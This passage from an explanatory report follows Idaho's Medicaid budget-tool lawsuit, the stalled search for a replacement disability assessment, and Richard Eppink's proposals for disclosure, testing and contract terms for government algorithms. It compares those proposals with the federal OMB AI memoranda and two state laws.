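Eppink's testimony leaves out his side's part in the selection. The people at the meeting may well have demanded transparency, as he says, but apparently nobody asked AAIDD about the manual. The Department was better placed to ask, since it was choosing the product and had already lost the dispute over the SIB-R, but the plaintiffs' lawyers had fought that dispute too. Winmill acknowledged that, with hindsight, the Department could have asked whether the manual could be made public. The purchasing rules Eppink's argument calls for should include that step.

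Winmill did hold the Department in contempt, but for a later delay. He had given it until June 2022 to introduce the new system. Idaho had accepted extra federal Medicaid money during the pandemic, on condition that it maintain its existing home and community services. The Department said federal officials had therefore told it to run the old and new assessments side by side. Instead, it decided to wait until the condition expired in March 2024. Winmill thought its reluctance to put people through two assessments had merit. But the Department had made the decision alone, without looking for money to run both or asking him for more time.

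He called the Department's claim that it had substantially complied "a close call." As a sanction, he ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring its progress. He refused to change the temporary budget rules because he thought changing them would slow the search for a replacement.

### The search for another assessment

Winmill had already appointed a special master, Ruby Moore, to help the two sides finish the settlement and report to him. Moore runs the Georgia Advocacy Office, a disability rights organization. According to the ACLU of Idaho, she must seek participants' views and help find an assessment they can understand. In March 2025 Winmill expected her to give him a timeline and a final deadline by 30 May.

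By September 2025 the state had narrowed its options to three assessments, according to *Community NOW!*, the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' page about a working group led by adults with disabilities and their families. Moore and Eppink spoke at the group's meeting that month. Eppink explained that the settlement agreement requires the Department to get feedback from participants and families on any assessment before choosing one. Adults with disabilities and parents were to rate the three options in October, and the council expected an announcement by the end of the year.

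But in January 2026 the Department was still looking for a new budget model, according to an overview the Idaho Legislature published with the minutes of a March committee meeting. The overview attributes the restart to a court order to find a completely different model, but the 2023 and 2024 rulings contain no such order. Dale left open the possibility of using the SIS-A with conditional access or another safeguard, and AAIDD's refusal ruled out that option.

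The restart may also reduce payments to the people who provide care. In 2022 the legislature approved money for new services under the planned system, and the Department later used it to raise payments to residential habilitation providers, who support people in their homes. The overview presents removing that money as an option, since the planned changes no longer apply. Together with a 4 percent cut already in force, removing it would put the providers' rates 10 percent below their September 2025 level.

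No announcement of a chosen assessment had come to light by December 2026, almost seven years after the settlement's outer target of January 2020. Until the new system is ready, each participant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

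## What disclosure, testing and contract terms does Eppink's argument require?

Eppink's central demand is that people affected by an automated system, and everyone else, should always have "the same information that the government does" about it. In the Senate testimony, Eppink said this includes whether an agency is using an automated system, how the system works, the data behind it, the algorithms and instructions it follows, and all test results. Access would begin when a government program first considers automating a decision and continue through design, launch and later evaluation.

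Before the lawsuit, the Department had not even told Idaho's participants that software was setting their budgets. Eppink called it a "lucky coincidence" that they found a legal aid lawyer who had time for the case.

Taken literally, "the same information" could include participants' medical records. Eppink probably meant anonymized data, like the data the plaintiffs received, but the testimony contains no privacy exception, and a regulation would need one.

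Eppink also asked that agencies have standards for deciding whether to automate a decision at all. Independent auditors, including some from outside government, would examine each system's safety, effectiveness and effects on civil rights before and after launch. The community would also review each system, and agencies would need rules for when to repair one and when to shut it down.

Each affected person would get notice, an easy way to opt out or have an informed human check the result, and a right to sue if the agency's own protections failed. The opt-out is the least developed of these ideas. A participant who opts out still needs a budget, and Idaho's human reviewers had worked without a written standard. An agency would have to write one before human review could protect participants much.

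Eppink thought the most important proposal was to involve the people affected in developing and assessing the system. Eppink admitted having "failed again and again" to spot problems that clients dealt with every day. Under the settlement agreement, the Department already had to encourage class members' active involvement throughout development and communicate with them in clear language. Eppink wanted regulations to impose the same duties elsewhere.

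The lawsuit succeeded, but by May 2023 it had run for 11 years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, all over one system in one bureau of one program in a state of 2 million people. A ruling also cannot fully undo the harm to someone who has already gone without care. Eppink therefore wanted agencies such as the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid for the federal government, to regulate automated systems, including simple formulas, in the programs they supervise, and to enforce those regulations.

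A CMS rule could apply in every state before launch, which no single lawsuit can do, but it would still depend on enforcement. The Department missed its deadlines even under a federal judge's supervision, which is a good reason to keep the right to sue.

### A person's evidence and the public's oversight

Eppink's claim that private interests can "never" outweigh due process sounds more absolute than the plaintiffs' request in court less than six weeks earlier. Their lawyers had asked only for conditional access to the User's Manual, for participants whose budgets had fallen.

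The two positions are compatible. A participant who can read the assessor's instructions in time to appeal has the evidence she needs, while AAIDD keeps its copyright and can still sell the manual. "Never" means the publisher's interest must give way if it conflicts with the participant's.

The plaintiffs' request is harder to reconcile with Eppink's demand for public access because it would have given journalists and researchers nothing. The difference makes sense, since due process and public oversight support different kinds of disclosure.

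Due process protects people who stand to lose something. It supports giving a person facing a benefit cut the reasons for the cut, her own scores, the formula and the assessor's instructions in time to contest the decision. It gives much weaker support to disclosure before the agency has made any individual decisions, and it does not entitle people who face no loss to the same records.

Public oversight is a reason to require a list of the systems in use, audits, published test results, and disclosure while designers can still change their plans. But the Constitution does not guarantee this kind of access, and the Supreme Court repeated in *McBurney v. Young* (2013) that there is no constitutional right to everything that freedom of information laws provide. Legislatures have to create such rights, and they can exempt trade secrets. Nobody loses care because a journalist cannot copy a manual,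 so a publisher's commercial interests can reasonably count for more here.

Sometimes, though, a person needs general information to contest an individual decision. K.C. could not have learned from her own file whether the deduction for her age was reasonable. Someone who suspects bias also needs results for whole groups. If people had been entitled to see only their own files, Idaho's worst faults would have stayed hidden.

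### Buying the SIS-A again

Eppink did not give the senators a model contract, so a purchasing officer would have to derive one from his testimony and the SIS-A dispute. The terms that follow are derived this way and are not Eppink's own.

When its working group was comparing three assessments, the Department could have asked each publisher whether it would let a person whose budget fell, and her lawyer, read the assessor's instructions and show them to a hearing officer. AAIDD would probably have refused, as it did whenever the Department asked later. The Department could then have chosen another product before building a budget model around AAIDD's.

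If a publisher agreed, the contract would have to state the permission explicitly. An appeal in Idaho can go through an informal review, a hearing, a review by the Department's director and then a court. Participants, their representatives and their experts would need permission to use the material at every stage. The SIB-R acknowledgment form could serve as a model for protecting the copyright.

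The contract should be open too. The US District Court for the District of Idaho recounted in its 2023 decision on the manual that the Department had earlier resisted giving the plaintiffs' lawyers unredacted SIS-A contract documents, warning that it might lose the assessment if it did. The court ordered the Department to produce them "come what may."

Testing rights would have to cover the assessment as well as the budget formula. The Department could have two assessors score the same people separately, to see how often they disagree and how much their disagreements change budgets. It would also need permission to give the manual to outside auditors and to publish their results.

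AAIDD's contract was with Liberty Healthcare, not the Department, so a promise of access that the Department secured from Liberty alone would not have bound AAIDD. Government contracts commonly address this with a "flow-down" clause, which requires the main contractor to put the same terms in its subcontracts. The Department should also read the publisher's license before signing and secure a right to enforce the access terms directly against the publisher.

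AAIDD's contract ended only 64 days after AAIDD gave notice. Idaho had not yet launched the new system; otherwise, it would have had about two months to replace an assessment used for roughly 4,000 people. A longer notice period would help, as would a lasting right to use the manual in appeals over budgets the Department had already set.

### When vendors refuse

The main drawback of these terms is that some vendors will not sell. AAIDD's withdrawal shows that this can happen, and Idaho has struggled to find a replacement. Other vendors may raise their prices.

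John Arnold, whose foundation developed a risk score for courts to use before trial, accepted this drawback when he endorsed an Idaho transparency bill. *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (Chaney, 2019) quotes him as warning that private companies might leave the field if they could not protect their intellectual property. He proposed that philanthropists pay for open tools, which a foundation can afford more easily than a publisher that depends on license fees. Avoiding vendors does not guarantee openness, however, since Idaho wrote its original formulas itself and still called them a trade secret.

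A more promising answer is for governments to bargain together. AAIDD could do without Idaho's business, but losing Medicaid programs across the country would be much more serious. If CMS required the same access terms everywhere, a publisher would have to accept them or give up the Medicaid market. Some might still leave, but conditional access would be a small concession for a publisher that already sells its manual for $130.

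Common terms would also spare each agency from drafting its own. Rayid Ghani, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told senators in September 2023 that shared procurement requirements and templates for AI did not exist. He thought better purchasing could prevent many of the harms that people discover only later, according to the hearing record, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024). The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, said federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors.

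Eppink's position is harder to defend for a commercial model whose value depends on secret code. Publishing the code could destroy that value, and most participants would learn little from it. An agency could instead publish the test results and instructions and let independent experts inspect the code under a confidentiality order. This might satisfy due process if the agency could still explain each decision, but it would not meet Eppink's demand that the public always have access to the algorithms.

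### What federal rules require

On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers how they buy it. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) still described M-25-22 as federal procurement policy in July 2026, and no replacement for either memorandum was known by December.

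The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Under M-25-21, AI that allocates care under public insurance is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not comply with the rules. An agency that cannot see the code must test the system in other ways, for example by submitting inputs and studying the outputs.

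| Eppink's demand | What the memoranda require of federal agencies |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of which systems are in use | A public inventory, updated every year |
| Public access to algorithms | Release of AI code where practicable, with exceptions that include contracts and intellectual property law |
| Public access to all test results | Contracts that let agencies share vendors' test results internally |
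| Audits from outside the agency | Review by someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Notice and opt-out | Neither is a minimum practice for high-impact AI, though pilot programs must offer both when possible |
| Human review | Timely review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Involvement of affected people | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| A right to sue | None, because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public |

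The memoranda come closest to Eppink's position in their rules on testing. Under M-25-22, vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation. Agencies are supposed to use their own test data and keep it from the vendor, which stops the vendor from tuning its product to pass. These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to contracts renewed since then.

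They differ most on secrecy. Because a contract can justify withholding code, an agency can sign away public access. Eppink wants federal policy to prohibit this.

Both memoranda's requirements for testing and buying AI apply to federal agencies. They do not cover Idaho's budgets because the Department is a state agency, even though federal money pays for much of its work. The Department must still follow the Constitution and Medicaid's notice and hearing rules.

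Even a federal agency might not have to test a system like Idaho's planned replacement. OMB's definition of AI doesn't exempt simple systems, but it excludes those that follow only rules written by people. The old budget tool might count as AI because software had fitted its dollar amounts to past data. The replacement probably would not, because it relied on a table of services. Regulations that also covered simple algorithms, as Eppink requests, would close this gap.

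Errors in state benefits systems can leave people without coverage. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, described Marie Noon, an eligible Michigan woman who went without Medicaid in 2025 because of a system error. It took months to get the state to reverse the decision. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported that in October 2025 senators asked companies that run such systems whether their state contracts tied payment to removing people from Medicaid, and whether the companies paid a penalty for wrongful terminations. The public access that Eppink proposes would let anyone look up the answers.

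Federal agencies can also loosen the rules considerably. M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a particular system, with a written risk assessment and usually a public summary. The Department of Homeland Security went further in October 2026, when it updated its policy to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, even a ban on a particular use (Wilkinson 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

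The phrase "principal basis" leaves room for interpretation too. M-25-21 presumes that AI for screening job applicants is high-impact. But in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside this stricter category, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. The Federation of American Scientists concluded in a 2026 assessment that giving agencies this much discretion makes the rules harder to apply consistently.

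Disclosure also requires agencies to keep the evidence. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether material counts as a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, and agencies may destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them. That is sensible for a discarded draft, but agencies should keep every version of a benefits system, since the plaintiffs in Idaho needed budget tools going back to 2007.

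### Two state laws

Idaho has already enacted much of Eppink's rule for a different kind of decision. In 2019, Greg Chaney, then a member of the Idaho House, sponsored a bill on pretrial risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. The original bill would have required proof that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it. According to Chaney, this requirement drew the most resistance because nobody could show that the existing tools met it. Legislators dropped the requirement and focused on transparency. The bill passed the House 66 to 2 and the Senate 33 to 0.

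The final law, section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, opens the data and documents behind a tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants have the right to review the calculations and data behind their own scores. A tool's builders and users cannot cite trade secrets or other intellectual property to withhold the underlying materials in discovery, the exchange of evidence between the sides in a court case.

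The law therefore serves both the person scored and the public. Unlike the federal memoranda, it overrides proprietary claims. But it covers only pretrial scores, so it would not have helped Medicaid participants. It also allows outsiders to test a tool but doesn't require the state to test it.

Texas took a narrower approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, the Act requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This rule suits chatbots, but it would not have required anyone to tell Matthew S. about the spreadsheet, because the assessor used it and he never interacted with it.

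### How much should government regulate its own AI?

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who testified alongside Eppink, was more optimistic about what AI could do for public services. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho, 2023) gives examples such as a Social Security Administration tool that lets judges check draft decisions for about 30 kinds of error. Ho thought the biggest obstacle was a shortage of expertise, since fewer than 2 percent of new AI PhDs went to work in government. He favored modular contracts, in which an agency buys a system in separate parts, because they make the system easier to assess and audit.

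The Idaho case supports Ho's point about expertise, because better-trained staff might have noticed the faulty records or asked about the manual. Ho also pointed out that 88 percent of federal agencies had failed to submit AI plans required by an executive order, which is a reason to doubt that regulation is enough. But Eppink's disclosure rules would give participants a way to challenge an agency's mistakes, which expertise inside the agency does not, so the two approaches work better together.

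Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advised a House committee in *The Federal Government In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2025) to speed up AI purchasing, cut the paperwork in federal contracts, and override some state AI laws. Thierer argued that conflicting state rules raise vendors' costs, which raises their bids and leaves government with fewer products to choose from. Thierer also cited an industry group's estimate that overriding state rules could benefit the federal budget by up to $269 billion over a decade. Part of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster growth, so it gives little idea of what Eppink's contract terms would cost.

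Thierer's concern about small vendors is reasonable, because large companies can more easily afford audits and disclosure. National contract terms would reduce that cost by replacing demands that vary by state. Congress could also drop requirements that produce little besides paperwork. But it could not exempt the Department from due process, so skipping the question about the manual to speed up the purchase would have led to the same dispute.
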